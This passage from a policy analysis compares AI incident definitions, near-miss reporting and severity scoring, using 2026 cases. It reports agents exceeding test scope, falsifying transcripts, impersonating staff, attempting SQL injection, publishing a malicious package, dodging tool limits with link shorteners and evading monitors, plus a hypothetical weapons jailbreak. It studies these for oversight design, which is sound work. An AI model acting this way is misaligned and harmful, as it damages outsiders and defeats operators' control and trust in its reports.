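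Responders rarely know the cause in the first hours, as Hugging Face found in July. A workable rule would be to treat an unexplained event as a possible control incident and reclassify it if evidence of an attacker emerges. Otherwise, a developer could avoid classifying an embarrassing event as a control incident by citing a suspected injection.

### Five cases under each definition

Three of the test cases are familiar: the Hugging Face breach, the 20 incomplete visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The fourth is the October 2026 theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports a loss of $6.3 billion.

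Muncaster (2026) recounts Binance's findings in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. In September, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded an engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, which they used to compromise two colleagues' machines. One of those machines held a token that gave permission to deploy software. On 29 October the attackers used stolen credentials to launch a malicious script, and Binance's wallets sent them more than 270 million coins in three cryptocurrencies. It is unclear which model the tool ran on, and whether the attackers manipulated the model or only used the tool's access.

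The fifth case is hypothetical. A user gets past a chatbot's safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat them, and obtains expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer finds the conversation a week later. As far as anyone knows, the user has not built a weapon.

In the table, "arguable" means the wording could support either answer. The verdicts on the police tip apply if nobody told the model to send it and it led to no arrest or injury.

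| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | False police tip | Binance theft | Weapons help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident | Yes | Probably not | Only if it harmed someone's reputation or rights | Yes | No (a hazard) |
| OECD serious AI incident | Arguable | No | No | Yes | No |
| OECD AI disaster | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU serious incident, Article 3(49) | Arguable | No | No | Probably, if the tool's role is enough | No |
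| EU serious incident, with the Commission's guidance | Yes | No | No | Probably, if the tool's role is enough | No |
| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | No, according to California; arguable | No | No | Probably not | No |
| US control incident | Yes | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant | No | No |
| US federal cybersecurity incident | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |

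Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it lost control of private code. This counts as harm to property under the OECD's definition. It is unclear whether the harm was serious, because the OECD leaves that threshold to each jurisdiction, and the same doubt applies to the EU's list. Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack, but OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway.

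**The visa applications and the police tip.** Most harm-based definitions exclude both cases, because a public authority received something false or useless but, on the facts assumed here, nobody was harmed. A tip that named an innocent person could damage that person's reputation, which the OECD counts as a matter of rights. The control test fits both cases far better, since the agencies give unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example. The first alternative in the cybersecurity definition is a poor fit for the visa applications, because the State Department said that its systems were never compromised. The second could apply if submitting them broke the law or the website's terms of use. A false police report might qualify in the same way, but that would stretch a definition meant to protect information and systems.

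**Binance.** The theft was a cybersecurity incident on any reading, but not a control incident, because attackers directed it. It meets the OECD's test because misuse of an AI tool contributed, at least indirectly, to a very large financial loss. It probably falls outside the state laws' definition, even though the loss was more than six times California's $1 billion threshold. That definition requires a frontier model to have done one of three listed things, such as committing theft without meaningful human oversight, and people were running this operation. Even if the definition did apply, the duty to report would fall on the developer of the model behind the tool, which might not know about the theft. The EU reporting duty has the same problem.

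The **weapons help** case may be the most alarming of the five, and no definition clearly covers it. Harm has not happened, so the OECD would call it a hazard, and neither the EU's list nor the second limb of the state laws applies. The fourth limb of those laws covers a model that deceives its developer, but here the user deceived the model. The case is not a control incident either, since a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, and an adversarial user asked for the answer. The only remaining candidate is the clause on acceptable use policies in the cybersecurity definition, which would also cover a customer who used the chatbot to send spam.

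### California's reading of the Hugging Face breach

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach fell below the state's threshold. His office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it does not address the fourth part of the definition, which concerns a model deceiving its developer and does not require a cybersecurity incident.

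The first three parts of the definition are easy to rule out because nobody was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion. In July, when few details were public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against each element of the fourth part in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

They were uncertain whether the first element, deception, was present. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide it. Then, on 26 August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified some transcripts. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by deceiving a monitor, although the agents may have been trying to fool the test's scorer more than OpenAI's staff.

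The second element concerns the setting. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, although Mission Local describes it as excluding all evaluations. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking against assigned targets, so Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met. The later evidence does not change that assessment.

They considered the third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of a disaster with more than 50 casualties. However, the agents carried out autonomous cyberattacks and evaded a developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the law lists. The law also doesn't define a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A developer could claim that the breach only revealed an existing risk, while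 a regulator could reply that revealing it is what "demonstrates" means.

California's conclusion is defensible, but the text did not require it, and Snow spoke 16 days before the best evidence of deception became public. Arnold and Llerena seem right to object more broadly that a developer often cannot know whether these elements are met until someone has investigated, when reports are supposed to provide the information that prompts an investigation.

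### Narrow or broad

The main arguments for a narrow definition are fairness and workload. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer first fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A company that faces such penalties should be able to tell in advance what it must report. A narrow definition also keeps the number of reports low, and a small office that receives ten a year can read every one.

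A broad definition of an incident could easily produce thousands of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the non-profit evaluator METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such shortcut counted as a broken control, the few reports that mattered would be hard to find.

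SB 53's definition is narrow but unclear. Its fourth limb has three elements that are open to dispute, and a developer must judge all of them for itself. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly qualified. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If companies file no reports, outsiders can't easily tell whether no qualifying incident has occurred or companies are ignoring their duty.

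The narrowness also defeats much of the law's purpose. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Reports limited to mass casualties and billion-dollar losses would add little, because the government would already know about such events. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's required annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "critical safety incident".

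Proposals for a wider trigger vary in scope. GovAI would include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of risk, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. They would treat loss of control and deception as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report, and would let a regulator refine the list over time. As a legal test, this is vague on its own because a developer would have to guess what a regulator would find surprising, but it becomes workable if the regulator publishes the list.

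OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover conduct that could defeat a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the visa applications, the police tip or the weapons help. The proposal closely matches the incident that OpenAI had already disclosed.

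How broadly an incident is defined should depend on how much a report requires. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach", and an incident report under the law needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty this light can cover many more events, with narrow categories kept for more burdensome disclosures. This is the most persuasive argument for a broad definition, provided that the reporting requirements remain light.

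### A model definition

No single test covers all five cases, so a shared framework would do better to accept any of them. Its definition could read:

An incident is an event, or a linked series of events, in which responders have reasonable grounds to believe that a frontier model, or an agent built on one, (a) contributed to death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legally protected rights, or substantial loss of money or property; (b) took a significant action outside the limits its operator had set or clearly implied, whether or not anyone else was affected; (c) came under the control of an unauthorised person, whether or not that person also copied or altered it, or gained unauthorised access to another party's system; or (d) gave a user substantial help towards a weapon capable of mass casualties. Responders record the suspected cause separately and may change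 it later.

All five cases would count as incidents, although Binance's would count only if its tool ran on a frontier model. The visa applications and the police tip fall under (b), Binance under (a) and (c), and the weapons help under (d). The breach of Hugging Face satisfies (b) and (c), and also (a) if the losses were substantial. An agent that goes beyond an injected instruction can satisfy both (b) and (c), so nobody has to settle the primary cause before calling it an incident. "Reasonable grounds" is based on the rules in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period.

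The definition has drawbacks. The developer makes the first judgement about whether an event was "significant" or "substantial", and it has an interest in finding that the event was neither. Part (d) requires someone to review users' conversations and distinguish a would-be attacker from a biologist with a legitimate question, and reviewers will sometimes accuse the wrong person. Part (c) overlaps with existing cybersecurity rules, so some events will require two sets of paperwork. Because suspicion is enough to meet the definition, companies will also create incident records for events that turn out not to be incidents, and their lawyers will object to this.

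Developers could use the definition to decide when to start an internal response, but be required to report only a shorter list of events to government. This would reduce the reporting burden, but only the developer would know about the other incidents, so regulators would need some way to inspect its records of them.

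## Near misses, internal tests and gradual harm

Definitions that require completed harm leave out near misses and cases where an agent broke its limits during a developer's internal tests but hurt nobody outside. They also leave out real harm that builds up across millions of users, because no single conversation looks like an incident.

### Near misses and hazards

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The closest OECD term is "hazard", which *Name it to tame it* defines as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" a harm on the OECD's list. A control near miss therefore came close to breaking an operator's limit, while a hazard could lead to actual harm. Because the OECD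 definition includes circumstances, it also covers a standing weakness, such as an unpatched server that no agent has accessed yet.

The OECD and the US guidance would classify some real cases differently. In October, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts how the agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers, impersonated Epoch staff and attempted an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the live one, twice. Nobody was harmed, so the OECD would class this as a hazard at most. Under the US guidance it is well past a near miss, because telling the agents to keep trying did not amount to telling them to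 impersonate people.

### When is a risk "reasonably foreseeable"?

The phrase works well enough for one-off events, but much less well for repeated misbehaviour across thousands of test runs. Suppose a developer runs a coding task 10,000 times, and in 300 runs the agent tries to open a password file outside its folder. File permissions block all 300 attempts, but one test environment in 1,000 has the wrong permissions. Each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, which few people would call foreseeable. But the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, and over ten such batches it rises to about 95%. The same behaviour can therefore look like a remote risk or a near certainty, depending on whether the developer assesses one attempt, one batch or ten batches. In practice, the developer also wouldn't know the 1-in-1,000 figure.

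The agencies leave companies to set their own criteria for near misses. A workable criterion is what stopped the agent. If a control the operator built to stop such attempts blocked this one, the developer can count it and track the total, so the 300 blocked attempts would take up one line in a table. If that control failed and something else prevented the incident, such as an engineer noticing it or the agent abandoning the attempt, the event is a near miss and needs a full write-up.

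Developers can also estimate how likely a worse outcome was by repeatedly restarting the model from a point in the transcript and seeing what it does next. An airline can't easily do this after two planes nearly collide. Anthropic used this method with an internal research model that had broken into outside systems, then stopped once it identified them as real. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack. That case was already an incident, but the same method would show whether an agent that stopped just short of causing one is likely to stop next time.

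### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

GovAI argues that near misses should be reportable by law. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. GovAI infers that those requirements have important gaps. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to make reporting mandatory, which is that before harm occurs, developers hold almost all the evidence and have the least incentive to report it.

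In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed agents using the package server to reach the internet. A duty to report near misses could have alerted someone outside the company to the weakness, if staff had recognised it.

The most obvious objection is the volume of reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns against mechanisms that are "too broad to be actionable". In Anthropic's own search, the first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. When Anthropic had Claude review those, it found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. A regulator that received every flagged transcript would be overwhelmed. Reporting blocked attempts as periodic totals, and filing full reports only where a control failed, would remove most of this problem. The regulator would still have to sort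 the reports it received, and *Trust but Verify* lists triage among the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53. An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes a near-miss register in which existing regulators set thresholds for their own fields and the country's AI Safety Institute looks for patterns across them.

Cost is a stronger objection. Using a model to review transcripts is cheap, but it can miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed its most worrying incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Careful human review costs far more, and small testing firms have few people to do it. At Trajectory Labs, for example, oversight lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.

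Companies also worry that a near-miss report may reveal an unfixed vulnerability or read like an admission of fault. When Anthropic published a set of minor cases in October, it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. These concerns are a good reason to keep reports confidential, as aviation has long done, but a weak reason not to report at all.

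Neely sees more promise in voluntary publication. Trajectory and Epoch each published an account of the October episode without any legal duty, and he thinks both were honest because each knew the other would publish. That may be true when two parties are involved, but a near miss inside a developer's own network usually has no outside witness, so a voluntary system is weakest there. GovAI's case is persuasive for failed controls, but not for every attempt that a working control blocked.

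### Events in training, evaluation and internal use

Most of the documented cases of 2026 began in a test or during training, partly because these settings are better logged and partly because they are unusually risky. Testers remove safeguards, set tasks that require hacking and leave agents to work for a long time. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

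Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the agents' escapes to faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, rather than to models outsmarting the people in charge of them. That explains how the agents got out in several cases, but it fits less well with a test that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. It did not do so in the other 34, although it had the same internet access. Better isolation would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed the model's readiness to exceed its intended scope.

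A test can do real damage to outsiders. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

Internal use has produced milder cases so far. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and models that used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web tool. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. These cases are mainly useful as early evidence of how a model responds to restrictions.

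The existing regimes reach these settings unevenly:

- **US guidance.** The October definition covers all three settings, but the guidance is voluntary.
- **California.** SB 53's definition does not depend on a model's release, but its high harm thresholds exclude most test cases. METR notes a separate duty on large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. Such a summary covers what could go wrong, so it need not mention a particular near miss.
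- **New York and Illinois.** Their laws, which share California's definition, take effect at the beginning of 2027.
- **European Union.** The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation, as Fischer and Presta report. The Office evidently regards an incident that began in an internal evaluation as its business.
- **Australia.** A government plan announced on 10 November includes rapid incident reporting and security controls "throughout development and deployment", according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

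GovAI's second recommendation, to include these settings in reporting rules, would settle whether the rules cover unreleased models. But it would change little in California unless legislators also lowered the harm thresholds.

### Telling a test result from an incident

Evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and they would have good reason to stop if every success counted as a reportable incident. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception depends on the purpose of the test, and a developer could later describe that purpose in a way that makes the exclusion apply.

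Two other facts are easier to check: whether the agent stayed within the scope that the testers had written down beforehand, and whether the effects stayed within systems whose owners had agreed to the test. If both are true, the behaviour is a test result, however alarming. Otherwise, it is an incident. For example, an agent told to attack a dummy server causes an incident if it switches off its monitor, even if nothing leaves the sandbox.

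In follow-up work, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. The model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The behaviour resembled the original incident, but the testers had set out to provoke it and it reached no real systems, so these runs count as test results. The nine AISI runs affected people who had not agreed to take part, which makes them incidents.

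The rule fails if nobody writes down the scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. Under the October guidance, operators should give agents a clear task scope and rules of engagement. A dated copy of the agent's instructions would also let an investigator check what the test was for.

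A test result can still point to a risk in ordinary use. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog suggests asking whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in deployment, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test, since a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. If both answers are yes, the developer has found something very close to an OECD hazard and should record it as one.

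### Harm that accumulates

Assessing events one at a time can miss the total harm when many small events share a cause, according to Gomez and colleagues. They cite the misuse of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Grouping the images as one incident captures the scale of the harm. EU financial rules already require firms to combine related IT incidents that have the same root cause.

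Grouping doesn't help when there are no distinct events to group. Gomez and colleagues call such cases "standing conditions", meaning continuing, low-level harms across a large population, with no clear start or end. Their main example is psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A reviewer usually can't tell from a single conversation whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot. This isn't a hazard either, because some of the harm is already happening.

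An ordinary incident trigger doesn't work for gradual harm. If any such harm sets it off, it will always be on and staff will learn to ignore it, but if it requires one severe event, it may never go off. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose triggering a response when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally.

### Monitoring against a tolerance

Financial firms already expect some fraud, compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose applying this practice to AI. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, and finally set tolerances.

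A hypothetical chatbot has 200 million conversations a week. Its developer counts those in which the model encourages a user's delusion. This usually happens in 40 conversations per million, and the developer tolerates up to 50 per million in any week.

| Week | Rate per million | Conversations affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8,000 | None |
| 2 | 43 | 8,600 | None |
| 3 | 47 | 9,400 | Staff look for a cause |
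| 4 | 52 | 10,400 | Tolerance breached: open an incident |

Perhaps an update in week 2 made the model more flattering. No single conversation would have revealed that, but the breach in week 4 gives responders a reason to compare model versions, and they know when it happened and how large it was.

This method can miss real harm and raise false alarms. Suppose teenagers account for 10 million of the conversations, and their rate quadruples to 160 per million while everyone else's stays at 40. The overall rate is then only 46, below the tolerance, so the developer needs separate limits for vulnerable groups. If use of the chatbot doubles while the rate stays at 40 per million, the number of affected conversations also doubles without a breach, so the developer also needs a limit on the total. A developer that checks only one million conversations a week would see more than 50 cases in about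 one week in 20 by chance, even if the true rate stayed at 40 per million.

Setting a tolerance also means accepting 8,000 harmful conversations a week as normal, and the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide that. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will otherwise set their own baselines, which nobody will examine. They have not tried the method on live data, and companies can't yet be compared because their categories differ. OpenAI counts "risk factors" for mental illness, whereas Anthropic counts "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps. Until the categories match, a regulator could require each developer to disclose its rate, counting method and tolerance, and could track changes within each company over time.

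## Classifying incidents by type and severity

Responders classify an incident by type and severity. They use the type to work out which specialists to call and what repair to expect, and the severity to decide how fast to work and which incident to handle first. Severity is harder to judge, because the scale has to combine harms that have no common unit, and responders often have to apply it before anyone knows the facts.

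### Dimensions of type

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides existing taxonomies into two families. The first classifies incidents by cause. For example, the causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository records who or what was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. The second classifies incidents by harm. A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US think tank, separates tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. Sidhu and colleagues consider multiple taxonomies less dangerous than multiple definitions. Definitions determine legal duties, so differences between them must eventually be reconciled, but two taxonomies can both describe the same incident.

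A responder dealing with frontier AI needs at least four labels:

- **Cause:** misuse by a user, malfunction, uninstructed action by an agent, or an outside attack.
- **Stage:** training, testing, internal use or deployment.
- **Kind of harm:** physical, financial, psychological, loss of private information, and so on.
- **Role of the AI:** the source of the incident, a tool in someone's hands, or the target.

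Applied to cases from earlier sections, the labels look like this:

| Case | Cause | Stage | Kind of harm | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Uninstructed action | Testing | Security and property | Source |
| Visa applications | Uninstructed action | Testing | Nuisance to a public authority | Source |
| Binance theft | Outside attack | Deployment | Financial | Tool, possibly also target |
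| Weapons help (hypothetical) | Misuse | Deployment | Physical, not yet realised | Tool |
| Chatbot that encourages delusions | Malfunction | Deployment | Psychological | Source |

The stage needs finer divisions than MIT's "before" and "after" deployment, which would put most of the 2026 cases in the same category. An incident may also need more than one stage. For example, the Hugging Face breach happened during testing, but agents had started leaving each other messages during training.

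Security specialists tend to assume an attacker when they list types of incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) sorts incidents into five domains (data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction), and its entries are mostly attacks such as data poisoning and model theft. The framework's executive summary has a different list, which adds bias, misuse and declining accuracy. Neither list has an obvious place for an agent that breaks out of a test. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That figure predates today's agents, and victims of attacks may be less likely to report them, but it is a good reason not to base the whole scheme on attackers.

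Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* comes closer, with nine categories designed for agents. "Capability breach" covers an agent that performs an unauthorised action, and "cascade" covers a failure that spreads through several agents. Both would describe the Hugging Face breach, so responders should be free to apply more than one category to an incident.

### The trouble with intent

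Cause is the label that responders are most likely to get wrong at first, especially if they have to classify intent. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents worked towards breaking in, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to, so two careful people could give opposite answers about intent on MIT's form.

The right response to an incident can depend on its type. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates "adversarial" loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from "accidental" loss of control, which has structural causes such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for the accidental kind and a planned series of escalating measures for the adversarial kind, because an adversary adapts to the response. The Hugging Face breach has features of both, since the agents coordinated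 in a way nobody had designed, which sounds accidental, but also worked around restrictions. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap.

Gomez and colleagues considered using intent as an escalation criterion but rejected it, partly because responders can rarely determine intent during triage. They point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out is the better way to classify severity. Responders should still record the cause, and how sure they are of it, because it affects the repair. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database records this confidence by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

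### The nuclear scale: the worst area decides

A severity rating usually serves several purposes. According to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, US agencies adopted a common schema so that they would agree on how severe an incident is, how urgently to respond, how senior the coordinators should be and how much to invest. Other fields produce such ratings in quite different ways.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, known as INES, in 1990. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) tells raters to assess an event in three areas:

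1. People and the environment.
2. Radiological barriers and controls inside the facility.
3. Defence in depth, meaning the layers of safeguards that should prevent an accident.

The rating is the highest of the three results. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and an event that kills one person through radiation Level 4.

Raters judge large nuclear accidents by the amount of radioactive material released instead of the doses people received, because a fast evacuation can keep doses low and make a large accident look minor. AI incidents raise the same problem. Hugging Face's response limited the damage, but a rating should also reflect the access the agents had already obtained.

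Raters can also add a level for factors such as inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture. Under a similar rule for AI, the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May and June could have raised the rating.

INES is less useful as a model for near misses. An event without actual consequences cannot go above Level 3, however close it came to disaster. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain disabled safety systems, and the IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* lists this "near accident" at Level 3, below an event that causes a single death. That ranking suits the scale's purpose, which is to tell the public what happened. The IAEA warns against using the scale to decide on emergency action, and it doesn't cover security events or malicious acts.

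### The US cyber score: a weighted average

The National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) rates cyber incidents from 0 to 100. The OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, lists its eight categories:

- functional impact;
- observed activity;
- location of the observed activity;
- characterisation of the actor;
- information impact;
- recoverability;
- dependency of other sectors;
- potential impact.

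The analyst picks an answer in each category. Each answer has a score *s*, each category has a weight *w*, and the result is the weighted mean:

Score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₈*s*₈) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₈)

As an example with only two categories and made-up values, suppose functional impact has a weight of 3 and a score of 80, and recoverability has a weight of 1 and a score of 20. The weighted mean is (3 × 80 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 65. The final score determines a colour-coded priority.

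CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* commit CISA to giving a federal agency a rating within one hour of its report. CISA's analysts judge the potential impact themselves rather than asking the victim. The scoring weights are a matter of policy, and the public tool does not disclose them. That tool, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, describes its own values as "notional" and advises organisations to choose values that suit their operations.

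A developer could reuse the arithmetic but would have to change the categories. None of the eight categories measures how much control an operator has lost over its own system, and "characterisation of the actor" is meant to describe an outsider whose skill and motives analysts can assess.

### Microsoft's priorities: a deadline for each level

Microsoft's workflow does without a formula. Staff compare the incident with four descriptions, and each comes with a response time.

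| Level | Description | Respond within | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now | 1 hour | Unauthorised payments |
| P1, high | The agent bypassed a policy and could cause harm | 4 hours | The kill switch fails |
| P2, medium | The agent behaved oddly, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | Unexpected use of a tool |
| P3, low | A configuration error that affects no user | 1 week | A faulty policy rule |

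This scale is easier for someone on call at three in the morning to use than eight weighted categories, but its descriptions leave room for disagreement. The visa applications could be P1, because the agent went outside its task, or P2, because it used a website unexpectedly and nobody confirmed any harm. The deadline is 4 hours for P1 and 24 hours for P2.

The scale also ranks actual harm above loss of control. It sets a four-hour deadline for an agent that its operator cannot switch off, but a one-hour deadline for a single unauthorised payment. That may be reasonable for an ordinary business agent, but a failed kill switch on a frontier model with hacking skills should be in the top level.

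### Scales made for AI

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA leave incident severity scores to future work, but they also tell organisations to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, with the agent's actions and their effect on internal or external systems as two factors. Until the agencies define the scores, each developer has to create its own scale, and companies may rate the same incident differently.

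The most developed scale for AI harm, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, rates past incidents on ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). When Gomez and colleagues tested a five-level harm scale on real cases, the sexualised images made with Grok and the psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, although regulators treated both as severe. The scale had no way to combine harms across categories. It also did not account for who was affected, so a sexualised image of a child would score the same as one of an adult. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the rating when the victims are especially vulnerable.

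Work on loss of control has also produced scales, though those described here all predate the October guidance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, proposes five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicators. At Level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. These levels describe the state of the whole field more than the severity of one event. The Hugging Face breach also spans Levels 1 and 2, because it started in an evaluation and ended on another company's production servers.

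Gruetzemacher's three severity classes cover only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which most incident scales would put at the top. Class 0 calls for measures such as isolating particular systems. Class 2 could mean shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. The worst documented incident of 2026 probably falls below Class 0, because OpenAI regained control with ordinary measures in ten days. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also distinguishes degrees of loss of control. Governments may need such scales one day, but responders ranking this year's incidents need finer distinctions among less severe ones.

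### A worked score

Here is a small scale of that sort, for illustration only. It has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 4:

- **Harm done:** from none (0) through nuisance (1) and substantial loss to an organisation (2) to serious injury or very large losses (3) and mass casualties (4).
- **Potential harm:** the worst outcome that was plausible when the incident stopped, on the same steps.
- **Control lost:** from none (0) to an agent that nobody can stop (4).
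- **Irreversibility:** from fully undone (0) to permanent (4). Gomez and colleagues break this down into whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore the affected society.
- **Spread:** from nobody outside the developer (0) to effects across society (4).

The weapons help case joins the two real ones because it combines no harm so far with enormous potential harm.

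| Dimension | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Weapons help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential harm | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Control lost | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Irreversibility | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Spread | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The breach gets 3 for lost control because the agents operated outside their limits for days before OpenAI understood what was happening. It gets 2 for irreversibility because Hugging Face could rebuild its machines, but nobody can guarantee that copied code stays private. The visa applications were a nuisance that officials could discard, whereas the developer in the weapons case cannot take the advice back.

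Let *P* be the score for potential harm, *M* the mean of the other four scores, and *p* the weight on potential harm. The total, from 0 to 100, is:

Score = 25 × [*pP* + (1 − *p*)*M*]

For the Hugging Face breach, *M* is (2 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25. With equal weights, *p* is 0.2 and the score is 25 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2.25) = 60.

| Weight on potential harm | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Weapons help |
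|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 19 | 31 |
| 20% (equal weights) | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| 50% | 66 | 22 | 66 |
| 70% | 69 | 23 | 79 |

The breach outranks the visa applications under any set of weights because it scores higher on all five dimensions, and extra weight on potential harm widens the gap. The order of the breach and the weapons help depends on the weight given to potential harm. They tie at 50%, and above that the weapons help ranks first.

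That tipping point is imprecise, because a one-point change in a single debatable score matters as much as the choice of weights. A rater could reasonably give the breach a 4 for potential harm, since agents with administrator access at a company that distributes AI models might have tampered with software that many others download. The weapons help would then never rank above the breach. If the rater gave the breach a 2, the tipping point would fall to 33%.

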